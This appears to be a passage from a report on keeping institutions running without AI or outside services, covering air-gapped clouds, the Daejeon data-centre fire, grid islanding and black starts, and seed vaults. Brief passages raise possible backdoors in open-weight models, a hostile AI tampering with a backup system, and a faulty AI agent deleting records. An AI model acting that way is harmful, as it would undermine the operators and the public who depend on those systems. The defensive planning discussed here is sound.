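Governments have used disconnected clouds for years. AWS opened a region for top-secret US government work in 2014, and in May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a cloud for US intelligence agencies that has no internet connection. Google sells an air-gapped cloud that runs on the customer's premises, can run its Gemini models and never needs to connect to Google. Some work on secure networks is already urgent. ARI cites reports that the US military used AI on classified data for real-time targeting in its operations in Iran.

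These products work without an outside network, but they still need electricity, spare parts and updates that someone carries in. Most also run versions of the models that the vendor's other customers use.

An operator can also run an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that define it, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Once an operator has a copy, the developer cannot switch it off. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the highest-ranked open-weight model on the tester Artificial Analysis's index in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

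A gap of a few months probably matters little for demand forecasting but could matter a great deal for finding intruders who use the newest models. Many Western governments would also hesitate to keep one of the best open-weight models as an emergency reserve, because those models are Chinese. The governments could inspect the weights, but nobody has a reliable way to rule out a hidden backdoor by doing so.

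### Who controls a site and whether it can run alone

Governments often cite sovereignty, meaning control over a site, to justify having their own data centres. This differs from independence, which is a site's ability to keep running when outside supplies and services stop.

Europe's planned AI gigafactories would mainly provide sovereignty. They could protect European users if a foreign company withdrew its service, but they would do much less in a long blackout. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of these large computing centres, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The Commission has described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip needed as much power as those on the small island, one gigafactory would draw about 180 megawatts,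 and without the grid it would burn more than a million litres of diesel a day.

Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of essential state records, such as its land and population registers, on its own servers in a government data centre in Luxembourg. This "data embassy" has protections similar to those of an ordinary embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Estonia would still have its records if an invader seized every server in the country, though it has not yet had to govern from the data embassy. The data embassy depends on Luxembourg for power, cooling and network connections, so it gives Estonia a distant second copy of its records but not a site that can run alone.

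Ukraine had less time to prepare. Ukrainian law had required government data to stay on servers inside the country, many of them in government buildings. Parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and agencies began moving their data to commercial clouds abroad. In June, Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile strike had hit a government data centre, but that Ukraine had kept its services going by spreading its systems across Europe.

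By moving data abroad, Ukraine gave up some physical control and became more dependent on foreign companies and international networks, but Russia could no longer destroy the data by bombing a few buildings in Ukraine. A sealed bunker in Kyiv would have been more isolated but still a single target. Microsoft sells cloud services and hosted some of the data, so it had an interest in describing the move this way. Still, distribution plausibly protects data from missile attacks on Ukraine, though a faulty update could reach copies in other countries.

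### South Korea's missing second copies

South Korea had full control of its government data centre in Daejeon, but on 26 September 2025 a fire broke out there while workers were moving the backup power supply's lithium-ion batteries. The fire damaged 96 of the centre's 647 systems, and officials shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*.

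Only 28 of the 647 systems had a backup server ready to take over, and none of the 96 damaged systems did (Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, 2025). The worst loss was G-Drive, where about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies kept their work files. The centre had made no outside backup because G-Drive's storage was too large and too slow. The fire destroyed 858 terabytes of files, which the government judged irrecoverable (Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*).

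The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709. It had restored the 40 most important ones by 31 October, Asia Business Daily reported, and the last of the 709 after 95 days. Some agencies kept working by using connected services that did not depend on the burnt building. Within a day, the disease control agency had set up a hotline and online forms to replace its national reporting system. It collected 3,913 case reports through the forms. Official records later showed 4,098 cases of the same diseases for the same period.

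*국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026) reports that South Korea has since sorted about 15,000 government systems into four grades by their effect on the public. The old grades had ranked some systems that protect lives and property too low. Each top-grade system must now have a working duplicate in a separate data centre and recover within an hour, while the lowest-grade systems have three weeks to recover. The government expects to complete backups for 13 priority systems by mid-2027. Another 121 systems at Daejeon will first copy their data in real time to a centre in Gongju, and will be able to run on servers there by 2028.

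Real-time copying would have saved the G-Drive files from the fire. It gives much less protection against malware or a faulty AI agent that deletes records, because the deletion can reach the second copy almost immediately. To recover from such a deletion, a government also needs older copies that stay offline, as Maersk found.

### Several data centres damaged together

A second site also has to be far enough from the first that one disaster is unlikely to disable both. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, groups of data centres that are physically separate but within about 100 kilometres of one another, according to Fortune (2026). If a fire or flood disables one zone, the others should take over.

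On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in the UAE region went offline (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). The telecommunications analyst Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that standard cloud backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

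*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore data customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, and that the whole Bahrain region was still offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. A customer with one copy in the affected UAE zone and another in Bahrain would have lost both, even though the copies were in different countries.

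AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. So distance helped those who had enough of it or could still reach their data in time, but they also needed somewhere to run their software. The American Security Project puts available data centre capacity at about 1%, which leaves little room for a whole region's customers to move at once, especially if they need AI chips. A compute island that lends capacity to others could help, but only if it has some to spare and can reconnect safely.

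### When the island has the same fault

Fuel, distance and spare parts do not protect against a defect in the model. The table below compares three islands the utility could build, assuming each has enough supplies.

| Failure | Same model | Different model | Conventional software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defect | Repeats the error | Avoids some errors | Avoids the model's errors but has its own |
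| Loss of a shared service | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working with far less fuel |
| Spreading compromise | Works if clean when it disconnects | Also resists some attacks on the main model | Resists attacks on AI models, but not ordinary malware |
| Hostile AI | May run the hostile AI itself | Safer, unless the AI has tampered with it | Removes AI from the island, but tampering remains possible |

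An island with the same model could build up an excellent record by handling cloud outages well, since these are common. That record would be almost no evidence of how the island would perform in a cold spell that the model misjudges.

A model from a different company should avoid some of these errors, but fewer than one might expect, because rival models often fail on the same questions. It may also run on the same chips and firmware, so a firmware fault that made certain calculations wrong could lead both models to give bad forecasts. Changing both the model and the chips would protect the utility more, but its engineers would have to maintain two sets of equipment and keep spares for both.

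Conventional software may be the best choice for demand forecasting. A simple program can estimate tomorrow's demand from the temperature, the day of the week and recent use. It could run on an ordinary server drawing half a kilowatt, which would need only about 270 litres of diesel for three months. It would usually be less accurate than a good AI model, and it too might forecast poorly on very cold evenings. But the utility could run it all the time and alert operators whenever its forecast differed sharply from the AI model's. This would make a silent defect easier to notice, whereas a sealed data centre kept in reserve for an outage cannot provide such a check.

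AI has no good conventional substitute for some work, such as searching large amounts of unfamiliar code for flaws. Conventional software may also contain code that AI wrote. ARI cites a claim by Microsoft's chief executive that AI writes about 30% of the company's code, and a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. ARI warns that a vulnerability in one model can spread to the software built on it. A utility that wants an island free of AI therefore needs to know whether its suppliers used AI to write the software, or keep a tested version from before they did.

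## Power grids that separate and restart

Even with AI-free software, the utility would need to know that its part of the grid could separate from the rest and keep operating, which engineers call islanding. Grid companies have tested islanding more thoroughly than anyone has tested other kinds of planned separation, and official investigations of large blackouts show where it fails.

### How part of a grid becomes an island

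An island forms and later rejoins the main grid in five steps:

1. Relays, which are devices that measure current, voltage and frequency, detect a disturbance.
2. The relays open circuit breakers on the lines to the rest of the grid, usually within a fraction of a second.
3. Generation inside the island has to match demand within seconds. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, and North American grids at 60. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.
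4. If the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding.
5. To reconnect, operators match the island's voltage, frequency and phase to those of the main grid. Phase is the timing of the peaks in the alternating current. If operators close the breaker when the peaks don't line up, the surge can damage generators.

Suppose a storm cuts off a town that uses 100 megawatts (MW) but whose own generators produce only 80. The generators' heavy rotors act as flywheels and hold, say, 400 megawatt-seconds of energy. The shortfall drains that energy, and the frequency at first falls each second by

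normal frequency × shortfall / (2 × stored energy)

which is 50 × 20 / (2 × 400), or 1.25 Hz. After 0.8 seconds it reaches 49 Hz, and relays disconnect 10 MW of demand. The frequency now falls half as fast and reaches 48.8 Hz about 0.3 seconds later. Relays disconnect another 10 MW, and the fall stops. Without load shedding, the frequency would reach 47.5 Hz two seconds after the separation. At about that level generators start to disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole town would go dark.

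The example leaves out the relays' short delay and any extra power the generators could supply. Even with both included, no operator could make these decisions in time, so engineers have to choose beforehand which customers will lose power first.

### Why a dead grid needs a black start

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid. If the grid is dead, operators need a black start, which begins with a generator that can start without outside power, such as a hydroelectric plant or a diesel engine.

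The first generator energises a line to a larger power station, which starts up and supplies the next one. Engineers call this route a crank path. Operators add customers a few at a time, because each addition has to match the available generation. If they add too many at once, the new island collapses and they have to start again. A live neighbouring grid makes restarting much easier, since it can supply the first power and hold the frequency steady.

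### Texas had few links to its neighbours

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). It exchanges power with neighbouring grids only through a few direct-current links, which don't require the grids' frequencies to match. In February 2021 extreme cold disabled power stations across the state. The federal energy regulator (FERC) and the organisation that sets US grid standards (NERC) investigated the outages and published their findings in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

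Shortly after midnight on 15 February, ERCOT's frequency began to drop. Operators ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding at 1:20 a.m. and soon ordered another 1,000, but generators kept failing. The frequency then fell so low that protective relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation after nine minutes, possibly blacking out the entire ERCOT grid. It stayed that low for more than four minutes before the load shedding raised it again.

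Grid operators avoided a total blackout, but load shedding lasted almost three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. The neighbouring Midcontinent grid operator, MISO, received nearly 13,000 MW at the peak from regions to its east, where the weather was milder, and passed some of it on to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP). On their worst days, SPP and southern MISO together averaged about 34,500 MW of generation out of service, almost the same as ERCOT's 34,000 MW. Yet at their worst points they shed a combined 3,418 MW of load, about a sixth as much as ERCOT. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different days and the regions had different reserves, but it suggests the links made a large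 difference.

More links would not have solved everything. The heavy transfers overloaded parts of the transmission network, so MISO cut the power flowing to SPP, and SPP had to shed more load. Texas would also have competed for the same supply. Neighbouring grids are most useful when they are outside the bad weather, and the same applies to backup AI models, which are most useful when they don't have the defect that caused the failure.

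Load shedding may also have deepened the shortage. Many gas wells and processing plants were not on the operators' lists of critical customers, so some lost power, and gas-fired power stations then lost fuel. Power outages of all kinds caused 23.5% of the decline in gas production, though FERC and NERC could not separate deliberate cuts from storm damage. The fuel problems began before the cuts, and 60% of the affected gas-fired units already had them when load shedding started.

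Texas had a version of the utility's cold-weather forecasting error. ERCOT's pre-winter forecast of peak demand for an unusually severe season was 14.3% too low. The equivalent forecasts for SPP and southern MISO were 4.8% and 5.7% too low. All three operators had relied on records with many mild winters and few cold ones. Separate organisations had made the same kind of error without sharing an AI model.

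If the grid had collapsed, Texas would have needed a black start with little outside help. NBC DFW reported that this was one reason federal investigators urged ERCOT to study building more links to other states. Brummitt and colleagues' models of partial connection also supported adding links.

### Spain and Portugal restarted with help from outside

On 28 April 2025, excessive voltage in Spain caused Spain and Portugal to lose power within about 90 seconds. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation disconnected in 78 seconds. Many of those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and caused more to disconnect.

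Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. The defence plans were designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, but the main problem here was overvoltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that shedding load can raise the voltage further, because lightly loaded lines tend to increase it. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored that review, but the official investigation also concluded that load shedding failed because of the overvoltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

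When the Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, relays opened the alternating-current lines to France. A small area of France near the border lost power briefly, but the separation protected the rest of the continent from any significant disturbance. It came too late for Spain and Portugal because their generators were already disconnecting.

The same links then helped to restart them. A preliminary timeline from ENTSO-E (2025) shows how quickly:

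| Local time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose power |
| 12:44 | First line from France to Spain live again |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco to Spain live again |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid restored |
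| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid restored |

In the 2025 blackout, Spain had outside power after 11 minutes. Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power, and needed more than three and a half hours to get its first black-start plant running. Portugal still finished sooner, but it had much less to restore. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) puts the lost demand at 5,900 MW in Portugal and 25,638 MW in Spain. By 07:00 the next morning, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95% of demand.

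Local restarts were much less reliable than the plans assumed. According to Power Magazine, attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units failed to start, and solar panels that nobody could control made the small electrical islands unstable. Telephone systems also failed at distribution companies and power stations, although the transmission operators' systems kept working.

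The expert panel recommends realistic black-start and island tests every three years and joint training for the companies involved. It also recommends that grid operators and important generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. Any institution planning to work without AI could follow the same advice, particularly if its staff plan to coordinate by telephone.

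### The Baltic states tried it on purpose

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had long shared a grid with Russia, which controlled its frequency. They disconnected at 09:09 on 8 February 2025 and ran as an island until 14:05 the next day, when they joined the continental European grid. Slides by Kutjuns (2025) show demand of 3,285 MW and generation of 3,281 MW at the moment of separation, so the island began closely balanced.

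The slides also give the system's stored energy as 30,742 megawatt-seconds. If a 400 MW power station had failed, the frequency would have begun to fall by about 0.33 Hz per second, using the formula applied to the town. It would have reached 49 Hz in about three seconds, which is enough time for fast automatic reserves to respond but not for human operators.

During the 29 hours, operators tested how well the island could control its frequency and voltage. Switchgear Magazine's *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian Power Systems Successfully Synchronised With Continental Europe* reported a 0.4 Hz deviation at noon on the first day. Consumers noticed nothing during the frequency tests, according to the Council of the European Union (2025).

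The test shows that three countries can run their grid alone for a day after preparation that Kutjuns describes as a project of almost 20 years. The operators chose the time, started with matching supply and demand, and faced no attacker or storm, so the result is weak evidence of how the grid would handle a sudden separation under worse conditions. The Baltic states also did not want to stay isolated. They moved from a grid they distrusted to a larger one they trusted, and kept the ability to run alone in between.

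### A campus that held through a storm

A microgrid is a small local network with its own generation that can work with the main grid or without it. When Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey in October 2012, the gas-fired plant on Princeton University's microgrid supplied much of the campus for more than a day while the surrounding area had no power. The plant could not carry the full load, so staff turned off less important equipment.

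The microgrid depended on a gas pipeline that kept working through the hurricane. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, a similar plant might have run short of gas, as the large power stations did. One success is also too little evidence to estimate how often microgrids keep running, and those that failed in storms have attracted less attention.

### Restarting a grid under cyberattack

The utility's engineers might have to restart equipment while someone is still attacking it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, studied this problem from 2016 to 2020 in a programme called RADICS. The programme aimed to restore power within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

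DARPA built a small grid on Plum Island, off Long Island, with miniature substations that worked like real ones. In each of seven exercises, utility volunteers and researchers tried to build a crank path to a "critical asset" while professional hackers attacked them. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* describes a trial of seven research projects on live 13.2-kilovolt equipment. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, told the outlet that the aim was to find the limits of the tools.

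In the November 2018 scenario, an attack had cut power across the country for weeks. Defense One (2018) reported that the players could get power to the asset only by routing electricity, substation by substation, from a utility that was still running. They also had to keep that utility free of malware. CyberScoop added that two mock utilities had to synchronise their systems while facing renewed attacks.

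The hardest part of restoring the grid was knowing which information to trust. Weiss explains in DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) that attackers can "make the grid not tell you the truth". A control screen might show that a substation has power when it doesn't, so nobody tries to restore it. Researchers therefore built tools that checked the state of the grid independently, and emergency networks that let responders communicate without using the compromised one. One team tested a sensor that measured a controller's radio emissions from a distance and used machine learning to detect unusual software. An intruder who altered the controller's own reports would not necessarily evade this sensor.

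Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built another tool, for modelling the grid when the control room's software is lost. Building the models by hand could take engineers days or weeks, and the tool cut this to minutes or seconds on an ordinary laptop. The laptop is a modest fallback, though it would need clean software and reliable data about the grid.

By the last exercise, in October 2020, the testbed had three utilities that had to work out how to power one another. Volunteers from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools, which researchers had run in earlier exercises. DARPA says the tools detected threats, but it doesn't report success rates or restoration times, or compare teams with and without the tools. The exercises therefore show that the approach can work on a small grid with experts nearby, but not that a utility could restart a city within seven days. According to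 the Idaho National Laboratory, the US Energy Department has since turned the exercises into a regular training program for utilities called Liberty Eclipse.

### How much AI runs the grid

Very little of the automation in these events was AI. Protective relays follow fixed rules, such as disconnecting a block of customers at 49 Hz. Control rooms also use programs that calculate what would happen if a line or generator failed. EPRI says these typically run every five or ten minutes, so operators who switch equipment rapidly can change the grid faster than the programs reassess it. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. The public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had.

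Grid companies still use AI mainly for forecasts and advice. Researchers have trained AI agents to operate simulated grids, and the French grid operator RTE has run competitions for them, but that is far from letting an agent open breakers on a real grid. Even so, the forecasts matter because they determine how many generators are ready for the evening peak.

Investigators of the Iberian blackout want automatic control of the devices that Spanish operators switched by hand, because manual switching was too slow. Simple fixed-rule controllers could do that job. If utilities choose AI for more of this work, they will also need to keep people who can operate the grid by hand, as Ukrainian crews did after a cyberattack in 2015.

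### Which lessons apply to AI

Load shedding has a direct equivalent in other institutions. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to process 1,000 claims a day, and its staff can process 300 by hand. If the AI fails, 700 claims a day will wait. The office can decide in advance that people with no other income come first, or it can leave the choice to whoever is on duty. Like a grid operator, it also needs to know which of its customers supply something it depends on.

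The Iberian restart is a strong argument for practising fallbacks. Some plants designed to start without outside power failed to do so when needed. An office that has never worked for a day without AI has even less reason to trust its fallback. The blackout also shows the danger of preparing for only one kind of failure, as an office would if it planned for a cloud outage but not a defective model.

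A failing AI model is harder to detect than a power shortage. Every power station on a grid can measure the frequency for itself, and a shortage lowers it within seconds. No such measurement reveals that an AI model has started to make bad decisions. A bank's model could misjudge loans for months before enough borrowers defaulted to expose the error. It is also harder to know when to reconnect. Grid operators can check that two grids are in step before closing the breaker between them, but a bank has no equally simple test that a repaired model is safe to use.

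The utility with the faulty forecasts is in a better position than the bank, because its meters would show that evening demand was higher than predicted. But the warning might come at six o'clock, and the generators the utility needed would take until midnight to start.

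## Seed vaults and island refuges

Spain could restart its grid with power from France, but lost crop varieties are harder to replace. Gene banks store seeds for plant breeders and researchers. If a bank loses a variety, it needs a living copy from somewhere else. The world has more than 850 gene banks, and a single broken freezer can put decades of a bank's work at risk, according to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. Many banks keep spare copies of their seeds inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic.

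### How the Svalbard vault works

The Svalbard seed vault opened in 2008 on the island of Spitsbergen, about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, an article from NordGen, the Nordic countries' gene bank, describes a tunnel that leads to three chambers under 40 to 60 metres of rock. Permafrost keeps the rock at −3°C to −5°C, and machines cool the chambers to −18°C, the recommended temperature for long-term storage.

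The vault's cooling machines run on electricity from the nearby town of Longyearbyen, and the vault has its own backup generators. The town closed its coal-fired power station in 2023 and now burns diesel that arrives by ship, so the vault is less self-sufficient than its location suggests. But it needs power much less urgently than a data centre does. If every machine stopped, the chambers would slowly warm to the temperature of the rock, and the seeds would stay frozen but would not last as long.

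Norway owns the Svalbard seed vault, and each gene bank owns the seeds it deposits. The gene bank dries a sample of at least 300 to 500 seeds, seals it in foil and ships it in a box. NordGen opens the vault for deposits about three times a year. Staff X-ray the box but never open it, and only the depositor can withdraw it. The depositor must also keep the original sample in long-term storage and a copy at another gene bank, so Svalbard normally holds the third copy.

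Each gene bank checks whether its seeds in Svalbard are still alive by testing seeds from the same harvest at home. When too few sprout, it grows a new crop and sends fresh seed. Svalbard staff do no testing, which keeps the vault simple but makes the third copy, in Svalbard, depend on the gene bank's work. If a gene bank dries a harvest badly, all three copies will be weak. Tests at home should eventually reveal that, but they would miss a badly sealed packet in Svalbard. Gene banks can deposit extra boxes of test seed to check for such problems.

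In June 2026 the vault held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that 21 gene banks added more than 16,000 samples on 13 October. Ukraine sent 773 of them. The total is now about 1.417 million, a little under a third of the vault's capacity.

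Newspapers often call the Svalbard Global Seed Vault a doomsday vault. Its operators write in *Purpose, operations and organisation* that it may have a role after a global catastrophe, but that its main value is as a backup for individual collections lost to war, natural disasters or mismanagement. So far, it has been used after a loss of that second kind, which affected one depositor while the others were unaffected.

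### The collection that Syria's war cut off

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas, or ICARDA, kept about 141,000 seed samples at Tel Hadia, 33 kilometres south of Aleppo. Many were old varieties and wild relatives of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas, some of which have probably disappeared from farmers' fields.

When war broke out in 2011, ICARDA already had more than 100,000 duplicates in Svalbard. Its staff sent three more shipments during the fighting, the last in January 2014. That brought the total to 116,476, more than 80% of the collection. They also sent nearly 14,000 unduplicated samples to Turkey. The last staff had to leave later that year.

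In 2015 ICARDA made the first withdrawal in the vault's history. Figures from ICARDA show that it took back everything it had deposited, in three stages:

| Year | Samples sent to Lebanon | Samples sent to Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |

ICARDA worked in stages because rebuilding was slow. Each packet held too few seeds to share with breeders, so ICARDA had to sow them, harvest the plants, then clean, dry and test the new seed. It processed more than 30,000 samples a year. Staff could grow wheat and barley in bulk, but they grew crops that cross-pollinate in separate cages to keep neighbouring varieties from mixing. Many of the cages held bumblebees to pollinate the plants. Working in stages also kept two-thirds of the backup in the vault while the first third was in the ground.

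ICARDA began returning fresh duplicates to Svalbard in 2017 and had sent 71,229 by October 2019. Another 1,172 samples arrived from Morocco in June 2026. According to a Syrian state news report republished by the Italian trade agency (ITA, 2026), the original collection at Tel Hadia is gone, but ICARDA lost fewer than 2,000 samples overall. ICARDA is now repairing the Syrian site, and the Crop Trust notes that ICARDA could restock the gene bank there from the rebuilt collection.

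This is the best evidence that a remote store can help an institution recover, but it is a single case. By November 2024, no other depositor had withdrawn seed. ICARDA had three years during the war to send more boxes. Its staff survived and knew how to grow the seed, two countries gave it land, and donors paid for years of work, while Norway had none of those people or fields. The boxes would have been far less useful if ICARDA had collapsed, because nobody else had the right to open them.

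### Water in the tunnel

In October 2016, less than nine years after the vault opened, heavy rain sent more water into the entrance tunnel than ever before. The seed chambers stayed dry. Smaller summer leaks had been a problem since the early years, and pumps had removed the water. The builders had expected the permafrost around the tunnel to refreeze after construction, but it hadn't refrozen properly.

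Crop Trust's *Press statement on the seed vault* lists the first repairs: drainage ditches, a waterproof wall and the removal of an electrical transformer that had been warming the tunnel. Norway then replaced the tunnel with a watertight one, finished in 2019, and put new cooling equipment in a separate building. In High North News' *Svalbard Seed Vault Reparations Nearly Complete*, a spokeswoman for Statsbygg, the state property agency, said the equipment would "assist" the permafrost and would not need to run all the time.

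The seeds were never in danger, but the episode shows that a passive defence can depend on an assumption about its surroundings. Norway could correct the mistake because people were watching the site and had money to repair it, whereas a sealed, unattended store might have filled with ice.

### Stores of software, manuals and data

In July 2020 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, placed a copy of it in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The Nordic gene bank began storing backup seeds in the same mine in 1984, before the seed vault existed. GitHub's Arctic Code Vault holds 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, mostly as patterns of tiny dots that a camera and a computer can decode. Each reel also carries instructions that a person can read with a magnifying lens. The film needs no power, and its maker expects it to last for centuries.

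The snapshot dates from 2 February 2020, more than a year before GitHub released its AI coding assistant, Copilot, so people wrote nearly all the code in it. If investigators found that AI tools had since put the same hidden flaw into thousands of programs, they could use the snapshot as a clean baseline for comparison. A utility that wants software from before its suppliers adopted AI could also look in an archive of this kind.

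An old copy also preserves old faults. The archive almost certainly includes Log4j, a widely used Java program, with a serious security flaw that researchers did not find until late 2021. Anyone who rebuilt a system from the 2020 code and connected it to a network would need the later fixes, and so would have to trust some work done after 2020.

A power company could not restart from the film either. GitHub left out most non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes, which excludes the weights of any large AI model, and the utility's relay settings and network drawings were never public. Besides the offline copies that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, the utility would need wiring diagrams, tools to install its software and a machine that can read the media. It might also keep several years of weather and demand records, since a simple forecasting program is of little use without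 them.

Adding copies to the store more often would reduce the work engineers have to redo after an attack. Suppose the utility seals a new copy three times a year, as often as the Svalbard vault opens, and keeps all the old ones. If an intruder waits 185 days before doing damage, the average that Palo Alto Networks found, the newest clean copy would be 185 to 307 days old, and engineers would have to redo up to ten months of changes. With monthly copies, the newest clean one would be 185 to 215 days old.

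Competing banks could share a backup store modelled on Svalbard's sealed boxes. Each bank would encrypt its recovery copies and leave them with the same host, which could not read them and could not alter them without being detected. But if an attack destroyed a bank's keys along with its main records, the bank could not decrypt its backup, so it would need to keep the keys offline somewhere else.

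Digital copies are easier to check than seeds because a computer can confirm in minutes that a file hasn't changed. But an unchanged file can still become useless. After ten years, the hardware it needs may be out of production, and the engineer who understood the settings may have retired. The closest equivalent to ICARDA's harvest is to build a working control room from the archive alone, on spare machines, with staff who did not write the instructions. A utility that does this every year or two will also keep a few people who know how to do it.

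### Refuges for people

Some researchers go further and propose refuges where a small population could survive a global catastrophe and later help rebuild. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, say a good refuge should be isolated and secret, and produce its own food. People should live there all the time, because a catastrophe might come without warning, and there should be enough of them to repopulate the world. They would need seeds, tools and libraries, and a way to monitor conditions outside so that they know when to leave. The refuge should also be pleasant enough that they would want to stay.

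Some of these aims conflict. Secrecy makes a refuge hard for latecomers to reach, and access for many people makes it hard to keep out disease. Baum and colleagues set the highest standard, "surface-independence", which means that a refuge is underground, underwater or in space and completely cut off from the Earth's surface. An underground refuge would overheat unless it could release its waste heat into something such as groundwater or ice.

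Few institutions planning for an AI failure need anything so extreme, but the requirement for permanent residents is still relevant to them. Staff in an office that works without AI every day can notice defects that might go undetected in an unused backup.

### How much would a refuge add?

Beckstead (2015) argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that a refuge is useful only if a catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when survivors elsewhere could not. Most proposed catastrophes fail to meet one of the last two conditions. An earthquake or hurricane leaves plenty of people outside to rebuild, while others, such as an alien invasion, would destroy the refuge too.

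The world also has many unplanned refuges. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each with a crew of more than 100 that could stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure. A purpose-built refuge would be expensive and add very little to the number of survivors or the stock of food. Beckstead thinks it might add isolation and coordination, since it would put people, supplies and skills in one place under one plan. He suspects that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear risk and emergency food production would do more good.

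Suppose a refuge would survive half of all global catastrophes, but in 98% of those, enough people elsewhere would survive to rebuild without it. The refuge would then matter in only 1% of catastrophes.

Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, reply that even a one percent increase in the chance of survival is worth considering. They also dispute that few catastrophes are large enough to require a refuge but small enough for one to withstand. Extreme catastrophes are rarer than moderate ones, so most of those that overwhelm the outside world should do so by a narrow margin. For example, if each doubling in severity makes a catastrophe four times rarer, a refuge that can withstand twice as much as the outside world would survive three-quarters of the catastrophes that the outside world would not. This argument is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes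 but much weaker for threats that search for survivors, since surviving those depends less on their size than on whether they find the refuge.

Turchin and Green estimate that the world has about a million islands, but that very few would make good refuges. They look for a remote island with fertile land, its own energy, high ground against tsunamis, a harbour and preferably no airport. They suggest a population of roughly 100 to 1,000. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It lies about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and the return trip by ship takes 28 days. About 45 people live there, at a scientific station, and the main island has some 3,000 sheep.

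Kerguelen's isolation would protect survivors but make it hard for them to help anyone else, especially since the island has no large trees and they might be unable to build ships to leave. New Zealand is less isolated but might be far more useful afterwards. Turchin and Green think it could maintain roughly mid-20th-century technology by itself, without an advanced computer industry. They also suggest storing seeds, books and data on inhabited islands, which would cost much less than building a new refuge.

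Beckstead's objection also applies to institutions. Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives reports light use of AI, which suggests that many organisations could still do without it for a while. An office built specially to work without AI adds little while such organisations are common. It becomes more valuable as they disappear, which can happen without anyone deciding that it should. Turchin and Green describe a similar loss among Arctic peoples, who become less able to survive alone as they come to rely on rifles and motorboats.

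### Places that kept a pandemic out

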